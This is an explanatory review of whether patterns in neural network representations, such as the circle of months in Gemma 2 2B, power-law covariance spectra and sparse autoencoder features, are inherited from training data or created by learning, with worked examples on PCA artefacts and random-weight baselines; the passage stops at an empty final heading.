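# Are regularities in neural network representations inherited from the data or created by learning?

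## The patterns to be explained and the ideas needed to discuss them

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets these numbers from examples. A trained network turns each input into lists of numbers on the way to its output, and these internal lists often form simple shapes when plotted as points. The same few shapes appear in networks with very different designs and purposes, and nobody can fully explain why.

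In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, prompts such as "The month of the year is January" and recorded the model's internal numbers at the end of each prompt. When they plotted the results, the twelve months formed a loop in calendar order, with December next to January. Gemma had learned from text and had never been shown a calendar diagram. The researchers found the same loop in a much simpler system that they fitted to English Wikipedia (they left May out when choosing the axes of that plot, because "may" is also a verb). In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) had already found circles of months and weekdays in two older language models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B.

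The loop might come from how people write about months in English, and perhaps any reasonable summary of their writing would contain one. It might instead come from learning, in which case similar loops should appear in networks that have never processed a sentence. Only in the second case could the loop reflect a general law of learning. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) suggests that if the internal structure of networks mostly mirrors the data, people who study networks may really be studying the data and whatever process generated it.

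The error of large networks falls predictably as they get more data and more parameters, and the rate of that fall determines how much more of each an improvement requires. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) describes a popular suggestion that this regularity is inherited from the data. This matters in practice because better data might change the rate if the suggestion is right, but effort should go into the network and its training if it is wrong.

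### Representations and training

A *representation* is the vector of numbers a network uses to encode an input or a word at some layer. We can treat this vector as a point in a space with one dimension per number, so we can speak of circles and directions. In Gemma 2 2B, each vector has 2,304 numbers, and the model computes a new one at each of its 26 layers for every word or piece of a word in the text.

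An *embedding* is a vector that represents an item such as a word. Older methods like word2vec give each word one fixed vector, regardless of context. Words with similar uses, such as "Monday" and "Tuesday", get nearby vectors. A language model also starts with fixed embeddings, but its later layers adjust them to the context, so the month "May" and the verb "may" can end up with different vectors.

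Training needs a *loss*, a number that measures how badly the network is doing. For a language model the usual loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. A probability of 0.25 costs about 1.39, and a probability of 0.5 costs about 0.69. *Gradient descent* then lowers the loss by small steps. Writing θ for the weights, L for the loss and η for the step size (the learning rate), each step is

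θ(new) = θ(old) − η ∇L(θ(old)),

where the gradient ∇L is the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each weight. With a single weight w, a loss of (w − 3)² and a learning rate of 0.1, a start at w = 0 has slope −6, so the first step moves w to 0.6 and the second to 1.08. Further steps creep towards 3. A large model does the same with billions of weights at once, usually with some refinements to the update rule.

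The next-word loss has no term for the shape of the internal vectors, so whatever shape they take is a by-product. Simon and colleagues list four components of a deep learning system: the architecture (how the network is wired), the data, the task that defines the loss, and the learning rule, which includes the random starting weights. A pattern in the vectors must come from some combination of these, or from the way it was measured.

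### Covariance, principal components and power laws

Vectors with thousands of dimensions are impossible to picture, so most of the patterns involve a summary of how the vectors vary. Suppose a network produced only two numbers per input, each with variance 1, and suppose the two tended to rise and fall together, with a covariance of 0.8. The covariance matrix is then a two-by-two table with 1 on the diagonal and 0.8 off it. For N vectors x with their mean subtracted, the general formula is

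Σ = (1/N) Σᵢ xᵢ xᵢᵀ.

An *eigenvector* of this matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and its *eigenvalue* is the amount of stretch. For a covariance matrix, the eigenvalue equals the variance of the data along that direction. In the example, the direction in which both numbers rise together has eigenvalue 1.8, and the direction in which one rises while the other falls has eigenvalue 0.2. The first direction accounts for 90% of the total variance, even though the two numbers have equal variance.

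*Principal component analysis*, or PCA, uses these eigenvectors as new axes, ordered from largest eigenvalue to smallest. The plot of the months uses the top two. The full list of eigenvalues, in the same order, is the *covariance spectrum*, which describes how variance spreads over directions. If the spectrum drops to almost nothing after three eigenvalues, the vectors lie close to a three-dimensional slice of their space.

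Real spectra seldom drop like that. They often follow a *power law*, in which the k-th eigenvalue is proportional to k to the power −α. The number α is the *exponent*. With α = 1, the tenth eigenvalue is a tenth of the first and the hundredth is a hundredth of it. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log λₖ = constant − α log k,

so a power law becomes a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes, and the steepness of the line is the exponent. Ghosh, Mondal and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Power laws in Deep Representation Learning*, found such lines in the intermediate layers of several kinds of image network, and they recall an earlier measurement in the visual cortex of mice with an exponent close to 1.

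Some authors write the power as 1 + α, so their α of 0.35 describes the same spectrum as an α of 1.35 in the notation above, which is used for all exponents here. It is also easy to see a straight line where there is none, or to fit one badly. Barkeshli and colleagues show this for loss curves, which level off at a floor that no model can get below. If the fit omits this floor, the exponent can come out at less than half its correct value.

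### Linear directions and linear probes

A concept has a *linear direction* if adding the same vector changes that concept for many different items. The standard example comes from word embeddings, where the step from "man" to "woman" is nearly the same vector as the step from "king" to "queen". Researchers have since found directions in language models for the truth of a statement, for longitude and latitude, and for a person's year of birth. These results led to the *linear representation hypothesis*. Engels and colleagues state it as two claims, that every representation lies along a line and that a model's state is a sum of vectors along a few of these lines, out of a very large number available.

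Engels and colleagues dispute the first part. They call a feature with several dimensions irreducible if no rotation or shift of the axes splits it into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur at the same time. A circle is irreducible by this definition. Knowing how far left or right a point on the circle lies narrows its height to two values, so the two coordinates are not independent, and no single line can represent both. The circle still lies in a flat two-dimensional plane inside the larger space, so it is linear in another sense.

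Researchers usually find a direction with a *linear probe*, a linear classifier or regression trained on the representations to test whether a property can be predicted from them. The probe computes w·x + b for a vector x, and the researcher chooses w and b so that the result matches the property. Karkada and colleagues trained probes to output the numerical year from the word embeddings of the years 1900 to 2020. They fitted each probe on 60 random years, tested it on 60 others, and varied how many principal components it received. At first, more components gave finer resolution. Once there were as many components as training years, the probe could match those years perfectly, but its error on the others rose sharply. Because a probe with enough inputs can fit any set of training examples, only its score on new examples is evidence that the representations encode the property. Even a good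 score doesn't show that the network uses the direction.

### Regularities in text and images

The training data have patterns of their own, and a handful of them come up repeatedly as suspected sources.

The oldest of these patterns is *Zipf's law*, under which a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its frequency rank. If the most common word in a collection occurs 60,000 times, the second should occur about 30,000 times, the third 20,000 and the hundredth 600. *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers* (Berman and Stapleton, 2026) traces the observation to a 1916 publication by Jean-Baptiste Estoup, well before it was named after the linguist George Kingsley Zipf.

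Zipf's law can only be an approximation. *Statistical laws in linguistics* (2015) gives a short proof. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so if the law held exactly, the word frequencies would add up to more than the whole text past some rank. If the most common word made up 7% of a text, that would happen at around the 900,000th word. Real curves bend downward among rare words, and *Zipf's law in 50 languages* (2018) reports this bend in all fifty. *Large-Scale Analysis of Zipf's Law in English Texts* (Moreno-Sánchez, Font-Clos and Corral, 2016) tested three versions of the law statistically on more than 30,000 English books. The best version fitted a little over 40% of them, which is decent for a law with one adjustable number.

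The input to a language model is a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. A common way to make tokens is to start from single characters and repeatedly merge the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. Berman and Stapleton found that repeated merging pushes token frequencies towards Zipf's law, so the frequencies in a model's input depend partly on this preprocessing step.

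The covariance eigenvalues of images follow a power law. Nearby pixels tend to have similar brightness, much like the two correlated numbers above, and this concentrates the variance in a few broad patterns of light and dark. In *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model*, Paquette, Xiao and Zhu (2026) measured an exponent of 1.35 between the 11th and 200th eigenvalues of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. At that rate, the variance at rank 200 is about 22 times smaller than at rank 20. The variances of individual pixels don't show this pattern. In photographs of faces, they are similar across the whole picture, according to *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models* (2026).

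Levi and Oz (2023), in *The Underlying Scaling Laws and Universal Statistical Structure of Complex Datasets*, found power-law eigenvalue spectra in five image collections, from handwritten digits to celebrity portraits, with exponents of at most 1.5. When they added increasing amounts of random noise to a collection of clothing pictures, the exponent fell from about 1.25 to 0, which is a flat spectrum. The power law therefore depends on correlations between pixels and is not an artefact of computing eigenvalues.

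The equivalent measurement is harder to interpret for text. *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Maloney, Roberts and Sully, 2022) plots a similar power law for Wikipedia articles, with no gap that would separate signal from noise. But words, unlike pixels, are not numbers, so the researchers first had to convert them into vectors, using GPT-2's embedding. They therefore computed the spectrum from vectors that a trained network had produced.

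Counting which words appear near each other avoids that problem. A *co-occurrence matrix* is a table of how much more or less often each pair of words appears together than chance predicts. Karkada and colleagues count pairs up to 16 words apart, giving closer pairs more weight. If Pᵢⱼ is the resulting probability of the pair, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are the probabilities of the separate words, then by chance alone Pᵢⱼ would equal PᵢPⱼ. The ratio Pᵢⱼ/(PᵢPⱼ) therefore measures the departure from chance, and its logarithm is the *pointwise mutual information*. If "ski" and "December" appeared together three times as often as chance predicts, the entry would be log 3, or about 1.1. A pair that never appears together would get minus infinity, which is awkward to compute with. Karkada and colleagues therefore replace the logarithm of the ratio y with 2(y − 1)/(y + 1), which is close to the logarithm for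 moderate values and stays between −2 and 2. For "ski" and "December" it gives exactly 1.

The remaining candidate is *hierarchy*. A poodle is a dog, a dog is a mammal and a mammal is an animal, and things that share a narrower category have more properties in common. In a table of similarities between animals, poodles and terriers would form a small block of high values inside a larger block of lower values for mammals. Sentences and pictures have a related nesting of parts, with words inside phrases and eyes inside faces.

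### The patterns

Most of these findings are recent, and some have already needed correction. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) examined the circle of weekdays in three language models and concluded that it behaves like seven separate states in a ring, with no meaningful values in between. In Llama-3.1-8B, mentioning an hour of the day moved a weekday's vector by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases like "very rainy" moved it about as much. "Circle" in the table below therefore describes how the points are arranged and does not imply that positions between them have meaning. *Capsule Lens* (2026), which includes a survey of reported shapes, describes the field's broad hypotheses as resting on "suggestive yet partial evidence".

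| Pattern | What it looks like | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Power-law activation spectrum | Eigenvalues of the covariance of representations fall as a power of rank | Image networks (Ghosh and colleagues) |
| Heavy-tailed weight spectrum | A weight matrix multiplied by its own transpose has many more very large eigenvalues than a random one would | Trained networks of several kinds (Simon and colleagues) |
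| Uneven use of embedding space | Vectors of common and rare words occupy different regions | Word embeddings and language models |
| Circles, curves and maps | Items lie in the order of a cycle, a timeline or a territory | Months, years, US states (Karkada and colleagues) |
| Analogies | Pairs with the same relation form parallelograms | man : woman, king : queen |
| Trees of categories | Categories sit at the corners of a solid shape, and different levels of the hierarchy use perpendicular directions | Language models (*Capsule Lens*) |
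| Linear concept directions | One displacement changes one property across many inputs | Truth of a statement (Engels and colleagues) |
| Circles for arithmetic | Numbers lie on circles in networks trained on clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 = 2 | Small purpose-built networks (Engels and colleagues) |
| Fractals of belief | Vectors form a fractal that encodes the probabilities of what comes next | Networks trained on artificial sequences (Engels and colleagues) |

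## What "inherited" and "created" mean, and how an experiment can separate them

A pattern in the table above could come from the data, the architecture, the learning process or the measurement. To find out which, an experimenter can change one factor, keep the others fixed, and see whether the pattern changes.

A pattern is *inherited* if one can predict it from statistics of the training data, for a wide range of learners, without knowing how the training went. It is *created by learning* if it changes when the objective, the optimizer or the training regime changes but the data stay the same. Neither definition fits a pattern that an untrained network already shows, and some patterns can be predicted from the data only if one also knows the training regime.

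### Changing one factor at a time

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran tests of this kind on how language models represent numbers. Their tokenizer gives every whole number from 0 to 999 its own embedding. They looked for features of the embeddings that repeat every T numbers, and found strong repetition at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every model trained on ordinary text. They also trained linear probes to predict a number's remainder after division by T, which for T = 10 is its last digit. They scored the probes on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

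To test the **data**, they kept a transformer (the standard design for language models) and its optimizer fixed and changed the text. In one version, they replaced every number with a random draw from the overall frequencies of numbers, so 7 was as common as before but appeared in arbitrary places. The repetition remained, but the last-digit score fell from 85.4 to chance. The frequencies of numbers are therefore enough to produce the repetition, while a readable last digit depends on which words and numbers appear together.

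Data include both inputs and targets, which can affect a network's representations differently. Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, analysed a simplified network with no nonlinear steps. Under their assumptions, multiplying the inputs by any invertible matrix leaves the trained hidden representation the same up to rotation and scaling, but transforming the targets changes it. Nobody had tested the prediction about targets when they wrote. Inputs and targets are hard to separate in a next-word model because the targets are words from the same text.

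The **architecture** can produce a pattern before any training, or it can affect what the network learns. If random weights already give the pattern, learning isn't needed, but examining an untrained network tests only this first possibility. Fu and colleagues found evidence of the second when they trained an LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, on the same text as the transformer. Its embeddings showed even stronger repetition, yet its probe scores stayed near chance. The scores rose when they added residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged.

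For **learning**, the factors to change are the loss, the optimizer, the learning rate and any regularization. Changing only one can be awkward. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026), a study of small image networks, a different activation function made training fail at a learning rate of 0.05. The experimenters lowered the rate to 0.04 and had to retrain the original network at that rate too, so that only the activation function differed. Isolating one factor is even harder when comparing ready-made models. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model's architectural family predicted the similarity of representations better than its data source did, but the paper concedes that architecture and objective are correlated with the kind of data a model gets.

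A test of the **measurement** either keeps the network and changes the procedure, or applies the procedure where there is no network. Fu and colleagues did both. They found the same periods of 2, 5 and 10 in the raw counts of numbers in the training text. They also proved that strong repetition doesn't guarantee that a probe can read the remainder. In their construction, each number has a last digit r and a block m, so 47 has r = 7 and m = 4, and its one-dimensional embedding is Ar + Bm. With A = B = 1, the numbers 47, 38 and 29 all have the embedding 11, so no probe can tell their last digits apart. The average embedding still depends on the last digit, so the repetition remains.

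### Copying, derivation and selection

Data can determine a pattern in more than one way. In *strong inheritance*, the same statistic appears in the data and in the representation, as with the periods in the number counts. In a *derivation*, a formula predicts the pattern from a different statistic of the data. Karkada and colleagues' loop of months may be an example, since they predict it from a table of word co-occurrences. *Selection* is a weaker relation, in which several solutions fit the data equally well and the training procedure determines which one the network reaches.

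Nakamuta and Teramae (2026), in *Learning Reshapes Power-Law Anisotropy in Internal Representations*, solved a model that shows both copying and derivation. The model is a very wide two-layer linear network whose input has variance λₖ along its k-th direction, with λₖ proportional to k^−α. The target multiplies the k-th input direction by a strength θₖ, and θₖ² falls as k^−β. The hidden representation has variance λₖwₖ² along direction k, where wₖ is the first layer's amplification of that direction.

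At the start, random weights amplify all directions equally, so the hidden exponent is α. It stays there in the *lazy regime*, where training hardly alters the hidden layer. In the *feature-learning regime*, the hidden layer changes substantially, and the exponent depends on how wₖ grows:

- Early in training, wₖ grows in proportion to λₖθₖ. The hidden variance is then proportional to λₖ³θₖ², which gives an exponent of 3α + β.
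- If mainly the first layer learns, wₖ ends up proportional to θₖ, and the exponent settles at α + β.
- If both layers learn, they split the work, so wₖ² is proportional to θₖ and the exponent settles at α + β/2.

With α = 1 and β = 0.8, the exponent starts at 1, rises towards 3.8 and then settles at 1.8 or 1.4. These values hold only for a range of leading directions, because the original α remains at high enough ranks. The lazy case is strong inheritance. In the other cases, the exponent can be derived from the inputs and targets together, but someone who knew only the data could not tell which formula to use. By the definitions above, learning creates the change in the exponent, even though α and β are both statistics of the data.

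Nakamuta and Teramae also cite an experiment in which researchers removed the correlations between pixels from images (called whitening) and showed the images to mice. Activity in the mice's visual cortex still followed a power law, so the cortex can't simply have copied it from the images.

Selection is easiest to see in a two-layer network that has to reproduce two inputs of variance 1. Both layers could leave the inputs unchanged, giving hidden variances of 1 and 1. Or the first layer could multiply one input by 10 and the second layer could divide it by 10. The output and the loss are the same, but the hidden variances are now 100 and 1, so the data and perfect performance together don't determine the hidden spectrum.

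Ziyin and Chuang work out what does fix it in their linear networks. *Stochastic gradient descent*, or SGD, computes each step from a small random batch of examples. With a finite learning rate η, it behaves approximately as if it were minimizing

average loss + η × average squared length of the gradient.

Among solutions with equal loss, the extra term favours those with small gradients. In the example, if the two labels are equally noisy, it favours equal hidden variances. Idealized training with infinitely small steps has no such term, so the final representation depends on the random starting weights. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, leads to another solution.

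### Principal component analysis as a test case

PCA is simple enough to be a useful check on these definitions. If PCA keeps one component in the earlier example of two correlated numbers, it keeps the direction in which both rise together, and the component's variance of 1.8 comes directly from the data. PCA adds no information, since anyone with the original numbers can compute the component.

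The objective, however, determines what is kept from the data. If the task is to predict the difference between the two numbers, the component that PCA keeps is useless for linear prediction because it is uncorrelated with that difference. A regression trained on the task would use only the direction that PCA discards, even though both methods receive the same inputs.

Even the spectrum of a full PCA, with every component kept, is easy to change. Dividing each component by its standard deviation makes all the variances equal to 1, which would turn a power law into a flat line. This step is reversible, so it loses no information. A network's spectrum likewise depends on how much the network stretches each direction, and stretching neither adds nor removes information. So the fact that a network can't add information doesn't show that its spectrum comes from the data.

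### Two datasets and two learners

We can sometimes say what share of a pattern is due to the data. The exponents below are invented but follow the formulas of Nakamuta and Teramae's model, which give α for the lazy learner and α + β/2 for a feature learner whose layers both learn. In the first table, the two datasets have equally steep targets.

| Same β | Lazy learner | Feature learner |
|---|---|---|
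| Dataset A (α = 1.0, β = 0.8) | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Dataset B (α = 1.5, β = 0.8) | 1.5 | 1.9 |

Switching from dataset A to dataset B adds 0.5 with either learner, and switching learners adds 0.4 with either dataset, so the effects are additive. The data account for 0.5 (56%) of the total rise from 1.0 to 1.9.

Now suppose the targets differ as well.

| Different β | Lazy learner | Feature learner |
|---|---|---|
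| Dataset A (α = 1.0, β = 0.4) | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Dataset B (α = 1.5, β = 2.0) | 1.5 | 2.5 |

The exponent rises by 1.5 in total. If we switch the dataset first, it rises by 0.5, and then by another 1.0 when we switch the learner, so the data get 33% of the credit. If we switch the learner first, it rises by 0.2, and then by 1.3 when we switch the dataset, so the data get 87%. Both calculations are right, and the table gives no reason to prefer either order. Because the data and the learner interact, the data have no single share of the rise.

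Geneticists had this argument decades ago about genes and environment. *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 2006, reprinted from 1974) uses the example of two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can count each man's bricks. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing their contributions by volume is absurd. Lewontin makes an exception for additive effects, where changing one factor makes the same difference whatever the other factor is. In the additive table, switching learners adds 0.4 with any dataset. But the percentage also depends on how far apart the datasets are. Replacing dataset B with one whose α is 3.0 would raise the data's share from 56% to 83% without any change to the learners, so the table of outcomes is more useful than any percentage computed from it.

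Such interactions occur in real networks and are sometimes strong enough to reverse an effect. Fu and colleagues trained a transformer and Mamba-2, a newer recurrent design, on the same text, using two optimizers, AdamW and Muon, for each. The transformer's last-digit score was 85.4 with Muon and 72.1 with AdamW, while Mamba-2's was 76.7 with Muon and 80.1 with AdamW. Muon's average lead of about 5 points therefore doesn't describe its effect on either architecture.

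### When different architectures agree

A common argument for inheritance goes like this:

1. Networks with different architectures, trained on the same data, show the same pattern.
2. If the architecture produced the pattern, it would differ between them.
3. Apart from the architecture, the only thing that could produce the pattern is the data.
4. Therefore the pattern comes from the data.

The main problem is the claim that only the data are left, because the networks usually also have similar losses and optimizers, and the same researcher measures them all in the same way. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) describes one rival explanation, the *simplicity bias* hypothesis that deep networks trained by SGD tend towards structurally simple representations. Simon and colleagues also point to recent work in which apparent agreement between networks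 depends crucially on the similarity measure.

Different architectures may also share the relevant feature. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random weights are more similar to each other than trained ones are, which data alone cannot explain.

Ziyin and Chuang's theorem is a counterexample to the argument. SGD brings two of their linear networks to the same hidden representation, up to rotation and scaling, even if the networks differ in depth, width and starting weights and receive differently transformed inputs. *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025), where the theorem first appeared, confirms this for two six-layer networks trained on randomly transformed images of handwritten digits. Almost none of the lowest-loss solutions agree in this way, so the agreement comes from SGD. The data are still necessary, since a feature found in only one network's inputs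 can break the match. It is unclear how far the result applies to real models. The proof assumes a linear target with noise that is independent of the input, and Ziyin and Chuang put the alignment of real models at around 0.2 on a scale where their networks score 1.

In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) make a more careful version of the argument. They found that 162 image models had many features in common, and they suggest that these features reflect the visual world rather than any particular model design. Untrained networks scored close to the minimum, so architecture alone is unlikely to be responsible. Among 64 models trained on the same classification task, architecture had no statistically significant effect, but the uncertainty was wide enough that it could explain up to 29% of the variation.

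But those 64 models were trained on the same task, and the task seems to matter. When Mahner and colleagues compared 23 networks with the same architecture and images but different tasks, the type of task clearly affected how many features they shared with other models. Agreement between models is better evidence that a regularity comes from the data when the models have less in common. The periods Fu and colleagues found in raw number counts are stronger evidence than agreement among any number of transformers, because counting involves no optimizer or loss.

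### When architectures give different exponents

The opposite argument is that the power law doesn't come from the data, because its exponent differs between architectures trained on the same data. If the power law came from the data, they should all have the same exponent.

Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney (2025), in *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality*, give the best case for the first step, which they call "power-law in, power-law out". Suppose the matrix that describes a network's features is Σ^½ M Σ^½, where Σ is the data covariance and M is what that matrix would be if the data had no such structure. If Σ has a power-law tail and the tail of M is light enough, the product has the same exponent as Σ. Changing the architecture would then change M but not the exponent. But the measured exponents of trained networks differ between architectures, so Hodgkinson and colleagues conclude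 that the data covariance can't be the only mechanism.

That conclusion is sound, but it is much weaker than saying that the power law doesn't come from the data. In the first table above, dataset B gives 1.5 with one learner and 1.9 with the other, and both numbers are 0.5 lower for dataset A. A difference between columns shows that the learner matters, but it doesn't show whether the data matter too. The data might also be why there is a power law at all, while the learner affects only its steepness.

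Some apparent differences between learners may come from how the exponents are measured. In Nakamuta and Teramae's model, the same network has different exponents at different ranks, so fitting a line to different ranges of ranks will give different results. A more informative experiment would use the same range for every fit, train both architectures on several datasets whose input exponents the experimenter has set, and test whether both networks' exponents change with the input exponents.

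## Patterns found without training, or produced by the measurement

Networks with random weights are also a good test of methods for finding patterns. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. Using the standard analyses of the time, they found brain regions that seemed to predict social emotions. The paper warns that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can likewise give plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

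### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that learns to rebuild another network's vectors as sums of a few directions from a long list. Researchers hope that each direction, called a *feature*, corresponds to one recognizable concept, such as legal terms or DNA sequences.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of language models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with four altered versions:

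- Pythia before its first training step, with its original random weights.
- A version in which they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance.
- The same, except that they kept the trained token embeddings.
- A control with all the trained weights, in which every occurrence of a token got a fresh random embedding. The word "dog" had a different vector each time it appeared.

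To score a feature, they gave a larger language model, Llama 3.1 70B, some passages that activated the feature and asked for a short explanation. They then showed Llama passages with certain tokens marked and asked it to use the explanation to judge which markings were correct, which should be easy if the explanation is good.

In Pythia-6.9B, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The SAEs also rebuilt the vectors with broadly similar accuracy for trained and random models. The random versions did worse in the smallest models, and the gap narrowed with size.

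The control is informative because it has trained weights and still fails. Readable features evidently depend on each token having a consistent vector, and random weights don't destroy that consistency. Suppose a vector is x = Dz, where the columns of D are directions and z is a list of mostly zeros that records which ones are present. A random layer that multiplies x by W gives

Wx = (WD)z.

The directions have changed, but z is the same, so an SAE can still identify the word. In that sense the features come from the text, and the random network preserves them. This may not be the whole explanation, because Heap and colleagues also found that a small random network with a nonlinear step made its outputs easier to describe with few directions, even when the inputs were pure noise. They leave open which effect matters more.

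### Differences that the scores miss

Heap and colleagues also found that trained and random transformers differ in how many different tokens activate each feature. In random models, a feature typically responded to one token or a handful, such as "trainers" or "papers". In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, and some of these broad features still had accurate explanations. The average score does not reflect this difference because single-word features are very easy to explain.

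Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found another difference by training many SAEs on GPT-2, each from different random starting weights. They counted a feature as reappearing if another SAE had a direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it (a cosine of 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). In their main setting, about 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs. When they gave GPT-2 itself random weights, the share of features that reappeared this often fell sharply, although Llama-style explanations of its features could still score highly.

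*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for 175 features directly in the dimensions of a model's vectors, without an SAE. It reports that, with random weights, none of the features were detectable in Qwen 3.5-4B or Gemma 3-4B, and 11 were detectable in Mistral 7B. The detection score for Qwen was 0.80 with trained weights and 0.61 with random ones, where chance is 0.5. Similarities between the input embeddings explain why the random score was above chance.

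Linear probes can miss the effect of training as badly as SAE scores do. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) probed a network that designs molecules, using vectors for 32,054 molecules. Drug-likeness had a probe score of 0.586 in the trained network and 0.581 in an untrained copy. For every other property, the two scores were within 0.036 of each other, and the untrained network scored slightly higher for size and weight. Only the trained network could design useful molecules that chemists could make. The probes picked up information that was already in each molecule's description, so their success is not evidence that the network learned chemistry.

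### Random parts inside the autoencoder

One can also keep the trained language model and randomize the SAE. An SAE has an encoder, which computes how active each feature is, and a decoder, which contains each feature's direction. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) froze either the encoder or the decoder at random values and trained the rest. In a milder version, they let each decoder direction move during training but kept its cosine similarity with its random starting direction at 0.8 or more.

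They trained these SAEs on the 12th layer of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 features each. The table gives results for one common SAE design. "Probe accuracy" is how often the single best feature correctly predicts a concept such as sentiment, where guessing gives 0.5. "Editing" measures whether changing the features can alter one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others.

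| SAE | Variance explained | Probe accuracy | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Directions kept near random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random directions | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Explanations of the features scored 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the SAE whose directions stayed close to their random starting values. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current tests can't establish that an SAE has found meaningful features.

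The directions in the second row are only partly random, because a cosine of 0.8 lets a direction turn by 37 degrees, which leaves 36% of its squared length free to be learned. But with the limit raised to 0.95, which leaves only about 10% free, probe accuracy was still 0.637 and the editing score 0.681. The fully frozen versions explain much less of the variance. Across models, layers and designs, full training gave significantly better results in 30 of 30 comparisons for variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Training the SAE therefore helps, but much less than one would expect if high scores required the right features.

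Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data whose true directions they knew. Each vector had 100 dimensions and was a sum of about 20 directions from a list of 3,200, some far more common than others. All four SAE designs explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common ones, so which features an SAE finds can partly reflect how often they occur in the data.

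### Waves and horseshoes from principal components

PCA can produce a smooth curve from data that don't contain one. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) studies a point that takes n independent random steps in a space with many more than n dimensions. Projected onto the top two principal components, the point's path looks like a parabola, often called a horseshoe.

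The reason lies in the eigenvectors. Put the positions in the rows of a matrix X and the steps in the rows of R. Each step is the difference between two successive positions, so SX = R, where S has 1 on its diagonal and −1 just below it. Random steps in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so with steps of length 1, RRᵀ is close to the identity matrix. The table of dot products between positions is then

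XXᵀ ≈ (SᵀS)⁻¹.

The eigenvectors of this table, after subtracting the mean position, give the path's coordinates on the principal components. Apart from its edges, SᵀS has 2 on the diagonal and −1 on either side. If we multiply it by a list of values cos(ωt), the entry for time t becomes

2cos(ωt) − cos(ω(t−1)) − cos(ω(t+1)) = 2(1 − cos ω) cos(ωt).

The matrix multiplies the wave by a constant, so the wave is an eigenvector. The inverse matrix has the same eigenvectors, but the slowest waves have its largest eigenvalues. For a long walk, the k-th component follows cos(πkt/n) and accounts for 6/(π²k²) of the variance, or 61%, 15% and 7% for the first three.

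The first principal component of a high-dimensional random walk traces half a cosine wave from start to finish, and the second traces a full wave. Since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, plotting the second against the first gives a parabola. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein confirmed these curves with a walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions. The variances of the components also follow a power law with exponent 2, even though the steps have no pattern.

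The same thing happens with other data if the similarity of two items depends only on how far apart they are in some order. *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (Park, 2024) derives a version for physical systems on a grid, where the eigenvalues are connected to a Fourier transform, which splits data into waves. If the order is a ring, there are no edges, and the sine and cosine of each frequency have equal eigenvalues. When the lowest-frequency pair has the largest eigenvalues after centring, the items form a circle when plotted on the top two components.

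If neighbouring months have similar vectors and similarity falls off smoothly around the calendar, PCA will arrange the months in a loop, so the loop is not evidence of anything beyond that similarity. The similarity itself still needs an explanation. In a random walk, positions close in time are similar because they share most of their steps, but nothing comparable forces "March" to be close to "April".

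Neuroscientists have encountered this problem in recordings of brain activity, where Shinn (2023) called such waves "phantom oscillations". In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, a commentary on that work, Dyer and Kording (2023) point out that PCA optimizes for specific statistical features of the data, which need not match the most intuitive explanation.

A wave-like plot doesn't prove that the data are random, either. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein recorded the weights of ResNet-50, an image network, as it trained. The path closely resembled a random walk, but its first principal component had more variance than a pure random walk would produce, which suggests that the weights also drifted steadily in one direction. They could detect this drift only by comparing the path with a pure random walk.

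### Right angles in high dimensions

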